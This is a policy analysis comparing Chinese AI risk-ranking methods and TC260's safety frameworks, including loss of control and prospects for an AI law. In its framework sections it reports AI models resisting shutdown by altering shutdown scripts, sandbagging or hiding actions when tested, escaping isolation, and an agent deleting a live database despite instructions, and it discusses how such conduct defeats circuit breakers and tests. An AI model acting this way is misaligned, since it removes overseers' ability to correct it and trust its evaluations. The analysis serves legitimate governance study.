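To decide what should be done, Qiao and colleagues rate each situation on two scales, urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm would reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Both ratings are qualitative, with no numerical cutoffs.

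The two scales produce four kinds of response:

- Urgent but local harms call for a rapid response, including warnings and remedies for victims.
- Widespread harms that build up slowly call for long-term monitoring and timely adjustment, such as retraining workers.
- Urgent harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse call for safeguards before deployment.
- Minor harms that are easy to correct call for routine management.

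The report places superintelligence among the harms that need safeguards before deployment. It recommends that research toward superintelligence, its deployment and its use be "approached cautiously until adequate safety and controllability have been established". The report defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, to include systems that only match the best human performance across important fields, so the recommended caution could apply earlier than the term suggests.

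CAICT's remedy for loss of control is long-term monitoring, which Qiao and colleagues reserve for slow changes in jobs and education. Monitoring makes sense if a dangerous system would develop gradually enough for people to react. If the system could improve itself faster than anyone expected, monitors might notice the problem too late to fix it. The two documents therefore differ partly over how much warning people would get, a question on which the Peking University group and Eric Xu of Huawei also disagree.

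The conference report is somewhat inconsistent about urgency. Superintelligence harms nobody today, so its urgency has to come from its possible speed and the short time to intervene. The executive summary applies the rule on safeguards before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, without mentioning urgency. This simpler version is easier to defend because it doesn't require calling a hypothetical system urgent.

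### TC260's grades

TC260 introduced its grading of AI risks in September 2025, in version 2.0 of its framework. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that assessors consider where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. They then choose one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three criteria and says that countermeasures should match the grade.

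These criteria describe an AI system and its setting more than a feared event. A hospital is a more sensitive setting than a game, and a mistake in an app with a hundred million users affects more people than one in a pilot project. Assessors can check where a system is used and how many people use it without having to estimate the chance of a disaster. Its level of intelligence is harder to establish, but they can test it.

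Grades of this kind are also easier to turn into rules for particular products. A regulator could tell a company that its medical chatbot belongs at the "major" level, but it would be much harder to tell the company what to do about a medium-low chance of losing control of AGI. SESEC reports that TC260 was inviting experts to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

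The grade may understate the danger of systems that have no application yet. A laboratory may be the only user of its most capable model, which would then score high on intelligence and very low on scale. The model could still count as extremely serious if the highest of the three scores decides the grade, but if assessors average the scores, it could rank below a popular shopping assistant. This is a practical problem, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before the public had access to some of the systems involved.

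### Three risks under the three methods

AI-assisted fraud, an autonomous cyberattack and loss of control of a superintelligent system show how the methods work. CAICT's rating of loss of control and Qiao and colleagues' placement of superintelligence are their own. The other entries below apply each method's criteria in the most natural way.

| Risk | CAICT | Conference report | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|
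| AI-assisted fraud | High if assessors count total losses, medium if they consider a typical victim | Rapid response | Depends on the product; often a middle level |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Medium before the 2026 break-ins, high after them | Rapid response for a local attack; safeguards before deployment if it could disable critical systems | Major or extremely serious if the agent has access to critical systems |
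| Loss of control of a superintelligent system | Medium-low, with long-term monitoring | Safeguards before deployment | Extremely serious if intelligence alone can decide the grade; otherwise unclear |

Fraud is the easiest risk to rank. Qiao and colleagues cite FBI records of criminals who have used AI-generated voices since April 2025 to pose as senior American officials. The method is easy to copy, so platforms and banks need to share reports quickly. CAICT's rating depends on whether it counts the loss to one family or to the whole country, and either choice is reasonable. TC260's criteria fit less well because fraudsters decide how they use a tool. A voice-cloning app made for video editors has a harmless intended use and modest intelligence, so its grade may reflect little of what criminals do with it.

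The risk of an autonomous cyberattack shows how a ranking can change within a year. When CAICT published its method, an assessor still had good reason, based on the PACEbench results, to call such an attack unlikely. Only after the Hugging Face break-in would the same assessor have had to call it likely and the technology mature, and so have ranked the risk correctly under CAICT's method.

The conference report could have asked for safeguards earlier, since an attack that spreads quickly through critical systems is dangerous even if nobody has seen one. It says that some models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own on practice networks without active defenses, but that they can't yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. TC260 now lists the case of an agent with a legitimate task starting an attack on its own.

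The rankings lead to different decisions about superintelligence. CAICT's approach would let a laboratory keep building more capable systems while institutes watched for signs of trouble, which puts the burden of proof on those who fear a disaster. The conference report by Qiao and colleagues would put that burden on the laboratory, which would first have to show that it could control what it was building.

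### An expected-loss calculation

The usual way to compare a frequent harm with a rare one is by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. The figures below are all invented.

Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs 10 billion yuan a year, and a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI system would cost 100 trillion yuan.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss in a year |
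|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Certain | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Catastrophe, high estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 100 trillion yuan | 100 billion yuan |
| Catastrophe, middle estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 100 trillion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Catastrophe, low estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

On the high estimate, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the catastrophe's expected annual harm is ten times that of fraud, while on the low estimate it is one-tenth. The two harms are equal when the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000.

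The ranking therefore depends on whether the true annual probability is above or below 1 in 10,000, which nobody can measure. If the probability were constant, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that it was below that level. Frontier AI has existed for only a few years, and the systems change so fast that a safe year with one generation is weak evidence about the next. Experts can offer estimates, but these could easily differ by a factor of a hundred even among well-informed people, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

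Another problem with CAICT's focus on the near term is that small annual risks accumulate. An annual chance of 1 in 1,000 looks negligible for next year, but over thirty years it adds up to about 3 percent. If good safeguards take ten years to develop, an institute that waits until the danger is likely in the near term will start too late.

Expected loss also doesn't determine how best to spend money, because some risks are easier to reduce than others. If spending 1 billion yuan on fraud prevention cuts fraud by a fifth, it saves 2 billion yuan a year. If spending the same amount on research into controlling AI lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percent of its value, it saves 1 billion yuan a year on the high estimate. Fraud prevention is then twice as good a use of the money, even though the catastrophe has ten times the expected loss. If the research lowered the chance by 10 percent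 instead, it would be five times as good as fraud prevention.

The best defense of CAICT's third variable is probably that when a technology is immature, nobody knows its design or its weak points, so money spent on controlling it may achieve little. That is a reason to spend less on a risk for now, but CAICT would do better to say so directly than to lower the risk's priority.

### Objections to counting likelihood

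CAICT has to assign a likelihood to loss of control, but Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term in the Chinese literature on AI. The paper distinguishes two meanings: a machine fails to work according to set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An institute can defend almost any rating if it doesn't say which meaning it is using. In the first sense, loss of control has already happened, since o3 ignored instructions to shut down. In the second, a lasting loss of control over AGI has not happened, and CAICT can reasonably call it unlikely for now.

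Ranking risks by likelihood also favors those that testers can already measure. ChinAI reports that CAICT and the technology company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model and labeled this a new type of content security risk. Nobody can produce a comparable percentage for a catastrophe, so the content risk can look better supported just because a laboratory can observe it repeatedly.

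Weng, who proposed planning for an AI "Chernobyl", objects that ordinary risk control neglects future effects. He wants safeguards that stop one generation from passing risks on to the next, including what he calls ethical debts and the breakdown of social ties. On this view, a low yearly probability should not lower a risk's priority very much, because people who had no say in the decision would live with the consequences. The argument is persuasive for irreversible harms, but planners can't use it to choose which of many possible disasters to prepare for.

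The main reason to keep likelihood in the ranking is that expected loss alone would always favor the most extreme scenario. People can imagine endless ways a technology might end civilization, and if the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability gives a higher expected loss than fraud. Likelihood is a crude filter, but without some filter a ministry would spend its whole budget on imagined disasters instead of helping fraud victims. CAICT's rating also allows for new evidence, and its decision in February 2026 to add loss of control to its safety benchmark suggests that it was serious about monitoring.

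### Objections to leaving likelihood out

The conference report has no separate scale for likelihood, but it still relies on judgments about what is plausible. Its measure of urgency includes how often a harm already occurs, and Qiao and colleagues use tests and expert opinion to explain why superintelligence deserves attention when many other imaginable disasters don't. They would be more convincing if they said how much evidence a scenario needs before a developer has to prepare for it. Without that threshold, a critic can object that they chose which disasters to take seriously before ranking them.

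The lack of numerical cutoffs makes such choices hard to check. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a new agent and still disagree about whether its possible harms are "local" or "widespread". Invented cutoffs would only give false precision, but a company that wants to release a model can use the vagueness to argue that routine management is enough.

Some of the safeguards also require skills that most governments lack. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for sharing reports of accidents and near misses. Requiring proof of control before anyone builds superintelligence works only if someone can judge the proof. Until someone can, the rule may amount to either trusting the developer or banning the work, and the report leaves open which. It also omits military AI, where a government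 might be least willing to wait for proof.

The reply to these objections is that people don't need an exact probability to justify a precaution that takes little effort. Before releasing a capable agent, a developer can test it for dangerous abilities and make sure that staff can shut it down. The effort is small compared with the harm from a serious accident, and these steps also help against ordinary failures. In July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after a user had told it to pause changes. The platform then separated its development databases from the live ones, which would have been worth doing even without an estimate of the odds.

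The reply is weaker for the most burdensome precaution, delaying superintelligence itself. Delay could set back medical and economic progress by years if the danger turned out to be small, so its value depends on how likely the danger is. Irreversibility still gives some reason to delay, because a society can end a delay that proves too long but may not be able to regain control once it is lost. The length of delay this justifies depends on the same unknown probability that CAICT's method requires.

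## How the national safety frameworks treat loss of control

TC260 grades AI products, but most of its framework describes the dangers of AI, including the danger that people lose control of it. The committee has issued a new edition every September since 2024, so readers can trace how experts working under the CAC reworded that danger as the technology changed. They listed it last among the risks in the first edition, but by the third they were describing part of it as a fault of existing models.

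TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted the text with companies, research institutes and specialist bodies, including a CAC center for data and technology. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the yearly revisions as "small steps, run fast" in a CCTV interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The first and third editions both name this approach, agile governance (敏捷治理), as a principle. It means regulating through light rules that officials revise often, rather than through one comprehensive law passed in advance.

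### Where the risks come from

Version 3.0 sorts risks into three classes by their origin. Inherent risks (内生) are flaws in the models, algorithms, training data and computing equipment. Application risks (应用) arise when people use AI, including through accidental or deliberate misuse. Derivative risks (衍生) are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and TC260 includes among them the possibility that AI might escape human control.

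A chatbot that invents a court ruling has an inherent flaw, using it to write a virus is an application risk, and an economy-wide fall in demand for clerks is a derivative risk. The official English text calls the last class "secondary" in the list of risks but "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures.

How a framework classifies a risk matters in practice because developers can be expected to find a flaw in their own model before they release it, while no one is obviously responsible for an effect on society.

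### Version 1.0: a remote social effect

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) had only two classes of risk, inherent and application. It divided application risks into risks to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics. "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" was the last of three ethical risks. One of the others was discrimination and a widening gap in access to AI, and the other was disruption of the traditional social order, including views on employment, fertility and education.

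The official English text says that "there is a risk" of AI acquiring external resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and trying to seize control from humans. A Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), is more tentative, saying such a future "could not be ruled out". The drafters did not explain how a system would come to do these things, and they put the scenario beside changing attitudes to having children.

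The frameworks' list of inherent model risks covered failures (opaque reasoning, bias, fragility and false output) and attacks (theft, tampering and misleading inputs). It did not include a model acting against its users' wishes.

The words "loss of control" did appear elsewhere in version 1.0, in an ordinary engineering sense. TC260 warned that improper use or an outside attack could cause AI systems in fields such as finance, energy and transport to fail or go out of control. This is the first of the two meanings Tsinghua CISS distinguished, in which a machine no longer works according to the rules. The scenario under ethics is the second, in which people can no longer manage the machine. TC260 treated the two as separate subjects in 2024.

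### Version 2.0: a sudden leap

The second edition, released on September 15, 2025, added an explanation of how AI could escape human control. According to The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that AI's intelligence could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap", after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. This is close to the intelligence explosion that the Peking University group described in 2021.

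TC260 also added the principle "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the front of the document. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix on trustworthy AI that lists human control first. The appendix calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision.

They also found a fuller discussion of weapons. TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and of terrorists obtaining such knowledge through AI systems that look up outside documents. In this usage, people lose control of information, though the AI system may still follow its instructions. Counting how often *shikong* ("loss of control") appears in the frameworks therefore overstates how much they deal with AI systems escaping human control.

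*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, describes the new edition as a shift from a static list of risks to governance over the full life cycle. SESEC explains that TC260 replaced guidelines for different groups of people with guidelines for different stages of a system's life. This approach suits loss of control better than a single check before release, because an agent can become dangerous later, when somebody connects it to a payment system or gives it a longer memory.

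### Version 3.0: a fault of present models

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" tendency (自加速态势), in which models and algorithms learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The phrasing resembles that of Zheng Nanning's July 2025 keynote, but the drafters may not have taken it from him.

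In the first of those sentences, the committee claims that AI now helps to improve AI, and in the second it makes no firm prediction about the future. It has accepted a premise that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs, though a skeptic could accept the same premise and still expect people to keep up with AI. The committee has also described a process that people could observe as it happens, whereas the leap in version 2.0 might come without warning.

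More importantly, TC260 now lists "behavior that deviates from expectations" as an inherent risk, under model safety alongside hallucination. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and external resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better evaluation. Still others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 names no model or company, but the examples closely match the shutdown experiment with o3 that CAICT cited and the break-ins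 of summer 2026.

Version 1.0 treated AI acquiring external resources by itself as a future risk, along with self-awareness and a desire for power. Version 3.0 lists the same behavior as a technical defect and doesn't mention self-awareness, because the model acquires resources only to complete its assigned task. The new description therefore avoids Yu Hai's objection that a machine without a mind cannot become a threat. It also makes the risk easier to study, since engineers can check whether a model disables a shutdown script but have no test for whether it consciously seeks power.

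TC260 has moved only part of the loss-of-control risk. It still mentions AI escaping human control when it introduces derivative risks, with the cautious words "may even" (甚至可能), so loss of control now appears in two classes. This split is reasonable, since a disobedient model and a permanent loss of human authority are very different events. Scientists disagree about whether one leads to the other, and the classification doesn't settle that. TC260 comes closest to linking them in the box, where it warns that as models act more independently, such behavior could let them evade human intervention and make safety tests less reliable.

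### Agents and the new annex

Version 3.0 also lists agents and robots separately among the application risks. Wen calls this a structural change in governance. He told CCTV that people used to bring things from the physical world into the virtual one, but that agents' actions in the virtual world now affect the physical one.

TC260 names four groups of agent risks:

- An agent may have too many permissions, or somebody may steal or fake its identity.
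- It may misunderstand what the user wants, drift from its task or have its goal hijacked.
- The tools and services it calls may be poisoned or overloaded.
- Its memory may be false, contaminated or stolen.

Most of these are familiar security problems caused by an attacker or a careless designer. Only the risks grouped under planning come close to loss of control. The worst case, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own, appears separately under threats to cybersecurity. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. According to a second box, faulty reasoning can turn directly into real actions when a model's behavioral limits, the isolation of its test environment and live monitoring are all too weak. The committee adds that one out-of-control robot can set off a chain of failures in a warehouse or a fleet.

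A new annex of about nine pages in Chinese, nearly twice the length of the other two annexes combined, sets out a risk management framework for agents. Huxiu's *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), a commentary that first appeared on WeChat, describes the edition as covering agents from design and deployment, through instructions, planning, tool use, memory and output, to shutdown. It gives the example of an agent asked to book a flight to Shanghai for up to 5,000 yuan. The agent has to read a calendar, confirm an identity, enter a booking system and pay, and it could exceed its authority at each step.

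According to the commentary, China is building systems to identify agents, authorize their actions and assign responsibility afterward, and the last of these is the least mature. This limits what an annex can achieve, because a company that knows how to shut down an agent still has less reason to be careful if nobody has decided who pays when the agent causes damage.

### Which dangers have a remedy

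The frameworks pair risks with countermeasures. Engineers could start on some of these countermeasures immediately, but others are only promises of further work.

| Danger | Countermeasure | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Keep such material out of training data (1.0 and 2.0) and trace how people end up using a system (1.0) | Specific |
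| People use AI for cyberattacks | Protect models from tampering and sensitive data from disclosure (1.0) | Nothing specific to attacks on others in this group of measures |
| Criminals turn open-weight models into malicious ones | Strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from such models (2.0) | Not specific |
| AI escapes control and seeks power | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers and "one-click control" (2.0) | Specific about the device, vague about when to use it |
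| Models deceive testers or hide their abilities | Tests that change with the technology, and several layers of checks (officials' account of 3.0) | Partly specific |
| AI improves itself faster than people can follow | Attention and vigilance (preface to 3.0) | Not specific |
| AI causes a catastrophe of any kind | Research into norms that all sides can accept (3.0) | Not specific, since the norms don't exist yet |

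The clearest remedy is the one for weapons. Sheehan and Singer reasonably call the answer on open-weight models "unsatisfying". Assessing how flaws spread does not show a developer how to stop a criminal from deliberately retraining the model.

Version 1.0 grouped uncontrollable AI under ethical risks, and its first measure for that group was to filter training data and verify outputs. This could reduce discrimination, but it would do little about a system that copies itself. Version 2.0 improved on this with circuit breakers, which would cut off an AI system before it could do more damage. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 intended them for "extreme situations", which leaves operators to decide what counts as extreme.

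A circuit breaker also works only if the system can't tamper with it. The models in the first box of version 3.0 kept running by altering or disabling their own shutdown scripts. This behavior, which TC260 recorded in 2026, makes the circuit breaker it had proposed a year earlier a weaker remedy. A switch that cuts the power from outside the model's reach would still work on a single machine, but it would be much less useful against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

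In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes tests of AI models whose content and setting change as the technology develops. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. Changing the tests makes them harder for a model to recognize. The outside checks help catch a company that hides bad results, but if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, all three groups may get the same false result.

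Even ordinary testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology center told CCTV that regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails were still missing and badly needed. His remark is useful evidence because he works for the regulator and made it at the launch of the new edition, when officials normally stress their achievements.

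### Innovation as the first priority

Warnings have grown stronger with each edition, but development still comes first. In 2024 one principle was to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". In 2026 TC260 again makes promoting AI's innovative development "the first priority" (第一要务). In the same sentence, it makes preventing risks the starting point and ultimate goal, and calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

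That sentence could support almost any policy, but the next principle is more definite. TC260 wants regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let companies try new products under supervision, so that innovators have room to make mistakes and correct them. It also wants timely measures against risks to people's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The corresponding passage in version 1.0 listed the first three risks but not the risk to human survival and development.

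Allowing room for mistakes makes sense for a faulty customer-service agent, because the company can apologize and fix the product. It doesn't work for mistakes that nobody can correct, such as, in the extreme case, one that causes human extinction. Version 3.0 contains both ideas, but the principle includes no rule for deciding when a product is too dangerous for a sandbox, and the risk grades are the natural place for one.

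Concern about loss of control also does not amount to support for slowing down. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying a week after the release that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

### Xi's speech and the official commentary

Xi Jinping addressed the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, two months before version 3.0 came out. According to The Straits Times, he called for close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

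"Intrinsic" and "derivative" appear to be two of TC260's three classes. If so, either the country's top leader has picked up technical terms from a non-binding framework, or his speechwriters and the committee draw on the same advisers. The connection is loose, because derivative risks include unemployment as well as escape from human control. Version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control ends with nearly the same phrase about human control. Such matches are routine in official Chinese texts, and this one doesn't show who influenced whom.

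Commentary published after the second edition was more explicit. An expert interpretation on the CAC's website said the new principle should guard against loss of control that threatens human survival and development, and raised the possibility of AI "breaking loose". In another explainer, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates. He wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. His examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behavior.

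The CAC decides what goes on its website, so the interpretation there has more official backing than a newspaper column. But regulators can publish an expert's strong words to show that experts support a document, without having to act on those words.

### A change of view or cautious wording

The new entry among the inherent risks is the best evidence that official experts have changed their minds. It describes specific faults in products of the kind that Chinese companies sell, including companies that help TC260 write its documents. If the experts had wanted only to sound responsible, they could have kept the old scenario about the distant future and made it more dramatic.

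The framework also seems to address people inside China. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience for version 2.0 was domestic, because TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, and because the first edition had already led to domestic standards. They weighed this against the official English translation and a stated link to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggested a foreign audience. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event, again with an English text, so their argument applies to it as well.

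On the other reading, the wording is stronger only because of the break-ins in the summer of 2026. Any committee updating a list of AI risks that September would have had to mention them, whatever its members thought about superintelligence. TC260 cites industry reports as its source for the incidents and says they involved "individual models". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, in contrast to the American debate about threats to humanity.

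Arcesati's point that "control" can be political also applies here. Sheehan and Singer say officials fear AI escaping human control, "and therefore the party's". Other officials worry about AI that someone else controls. The day before the release of version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. An official with this worry can support a principle of preventing loss of control without expecting any AI to turn against humans.

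The point about the news is weaker than it looks, since sensible people also revise a list when they see new evidence. People can also believe AI is governable and still worry about losing control of it, because if they thought control was hopeless, they would have no reason to design circuit breakers. The frameworks are good evidence that Chinese technical officials now regard uncontrolled behavior by AI as real, but much weaker evidence that the leadership would give up any development to prevent it. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

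The framework has more influence than its non-binding status suggests. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) introduces version 3.0 as something "the Chinese government issued", and companies may well read it that way. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, even though it isn't mandatory law, and adds that companies that follow it voluntarily can gain users' trust.

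The framework's influence has so far depended on the risk. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 standards for labeling AI-generated content were in effect. Labeling protects people from deepfakes and other false content, which are present risks. By contrast, the committee omitted its February 2024 warnings about models that copy themselves or deceive people from the first draft of a national standard.

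## Whether Chinese law should address extreme risks now

A company that ignores TC260's warnings about models that deceive their testers breaks no law. Chinese legal scholars have argued since 2023 about what a general AI law should contain, and more recently some have asked whether it should deal with catastrophes that have not happened. They start from rules that officials wrote for other problems.

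### What the rules cover now

| Text | Date | Does it bind companies? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Yes | Unfair pricing, personalized feeds, minors |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | In force January 2023 | Yes | Deepfakes and other synthetic media |
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Yes | Content, discrimination, users' rights |
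| Measures on labeling AI content | In force September 2025 | Yes | Telling people what AI has made |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Part of a binding law, but it gives developers no new duties | State support for AI, ethics, risk monitoring |
| Measures on AI ethics review | Issued April 2026 | Yes | Review of research and development projects |
| Guidelines on agents | Issued May 2026 | Guidance | Agents that act improperly |
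| Measures on AI companions | In force July 2026 | Yes | Emotional dependence, minors |

Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that China's system of AI regulation has basically taken shape. That is fair for present risks. For extreme risks, the closest thing to a safety check before release is Article 17 of the measures on generative AI, which requires a service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people to register and pass a security assessment. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by James Zhang, Miles Kodama and colleagues, the provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately reliable. An assessor could stretch "reliable" to cover whether a model copies itself to another server, but none of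 the criteria covers that directly.

The measures also apply only to services for the public. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who each led one of the main expert drafts of an AI law, wrote in *Science* with staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek that this narrow scope is good for innovation. According to Concordia AI, Chinese rules focus on providers and exempt research and the open release of models. The exemption spares university laboratories pointless paperwork, but it also means the rules don't cover the stage when developers and evaluators are still testing, which is when the break-ins of summer 2026 happened.

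The ethics measures do reach that stage. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued the final text on April 2, 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must now set up committees to review AI projects before work proceeds, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. Concordia AI expects the effect to depend on details still to come, such as the skills required of reviewers. These committees would be an obvious way for officials to ask developers about dangerous abilities without waiting for a new law.

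The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law has received more attention than it deserves. It is in the chapter on support and promotion, and it commits the government to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* suggests that the clause may lead to further regulations. The overview also mentions a draft rule on digital avatars that the CAC published in April 2026.

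The May guidelines on agents come closer to addressing extreme risks. Under the guidelines, the Straits Times reports, developers should get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so the phrase probably has its ordinary engineering meaning. Such guidelines set out what regulators expect of companies and usually carry no penalties of their own.

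The companion rules show that Chinese regulators can write detailed requirements when the harm is familiar. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user seemed suicidal. The final version instead requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC and its partner agencies softened that duty and others that industry would have struggled to meet at scale, but they also banned virtual partners for minors. Nobody knows the warning signs of a loss of control as well as everyone involved in these rules knew those of suicide.

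Courts have been addressing the rest under existing law. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false AI output. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*, notes that the articles are based on the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes already in force.

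### An AI law that stays under study

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous, the State Council "quietly" announced, in DigiChina's words, that it would work toward an AI law. The legislature's later plans were vaguer, and Concordia AI took this to mean that a comprehensive law was still possible but not urgent. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports that Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress, also saw no immediate urgency when he spoke at a forum in Beijing, and that he was reluctant to borrow the European Union's method of sorting AI by risk.

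Officials became more open to AI legislation over the following year. In November 2025 a vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, was among the senior officials who called for legal "red lines and high lines" for AI, according to China Daily (2025). In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). At a press conference that year, another vice-minister, Wu Zeng, spoke of "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development. Huanqiu's report (2026) lists the plan under the promotion of science and technology. In the same report, Wu also praises "small incision" (小切口) lawmaking, meaning short laws that each deal with a narrow problem.

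Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the legislature's research office, set out his views in a journal article that April. According to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026), the article shows some new priorities and much continuity. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

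Sun's statement is weak evidence that a law is coming soon. He Rong had promised the same acceleration five months earlier, and faster research doesn't mean a draft is about to be published. Sun was also addressing foreign diplomats, and his ministry doesn't write the law. Still, a senior legislator openly denied the urgency in 2025, and in 2026 officials from two ministries chose to say publicly that the work was speeding up.

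### What the expert drafts say about catastrophe

Scholars have meanwhile written several drafts of the law. The first version of the Model Law, in August 2023, came out of a research project on AI ethics review at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2023). The drafts differ a lot in how directly they address catastrophic risk.

| Draft | Provision closest to catastrophic risk |
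|---|---|
| CASS group, Model Law 2.0 (April 2024) | A "negative list" of AI that needs a permit, with record-filing for the rest |
| China University of Political Science and Law group (2024) | A general duty to assess safety risks and keep AI under human supervision |
| CASS group, outline of Model Law 4.0 (spring 2026) | Duties to prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures |
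| Nanjing University, Basic Law 1.0 (April 2026) | A high-risk class that includes AI that may trigger "systemic risk" |
| Zhejiang University, version 1.0 (October 2026) | Press coverage concerns copyright, model errors and deepfakes |

MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) describes the drafters of version 2.0 as experts from 20 academies and universities, some of them government advisers. Their proposed negative list could cover a dangerous model if the model were added in time. The human supervision provision in the 2024 draft from the China University of Political Science and Law is similarly broad. Article 9, in CSET's translation, requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up supervision and audits. These requirements would suit a hiring tool as well as a self-improving agent.

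The CASS outline goes furthest. Concordia AI reports that the outline names the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large models that other products run on. It would require developers to monitor and assess those risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophe, and a separate point extends this to agents. The scholars around the China University of Political Science and Law moved in the same direction at about the same time, writing in an article on research topics that risks become "systemic and extreme" as AI grows more capable. They asked for warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and accountability. The two groups increasingly share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

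The Nanjing draft is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations. Its high-risk class consists mostly of AI used in particular settings, such as courts, hospitals, hiring and critical infrastructure, though it also covers AI capable of large-scale dissemination or automated decision-making. A model in training has no use yet, so a law that classifies AI by use would not cover it until later. The lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for four parallel laws, including one on regulating risk, and he may intend that law to address extreme risks.

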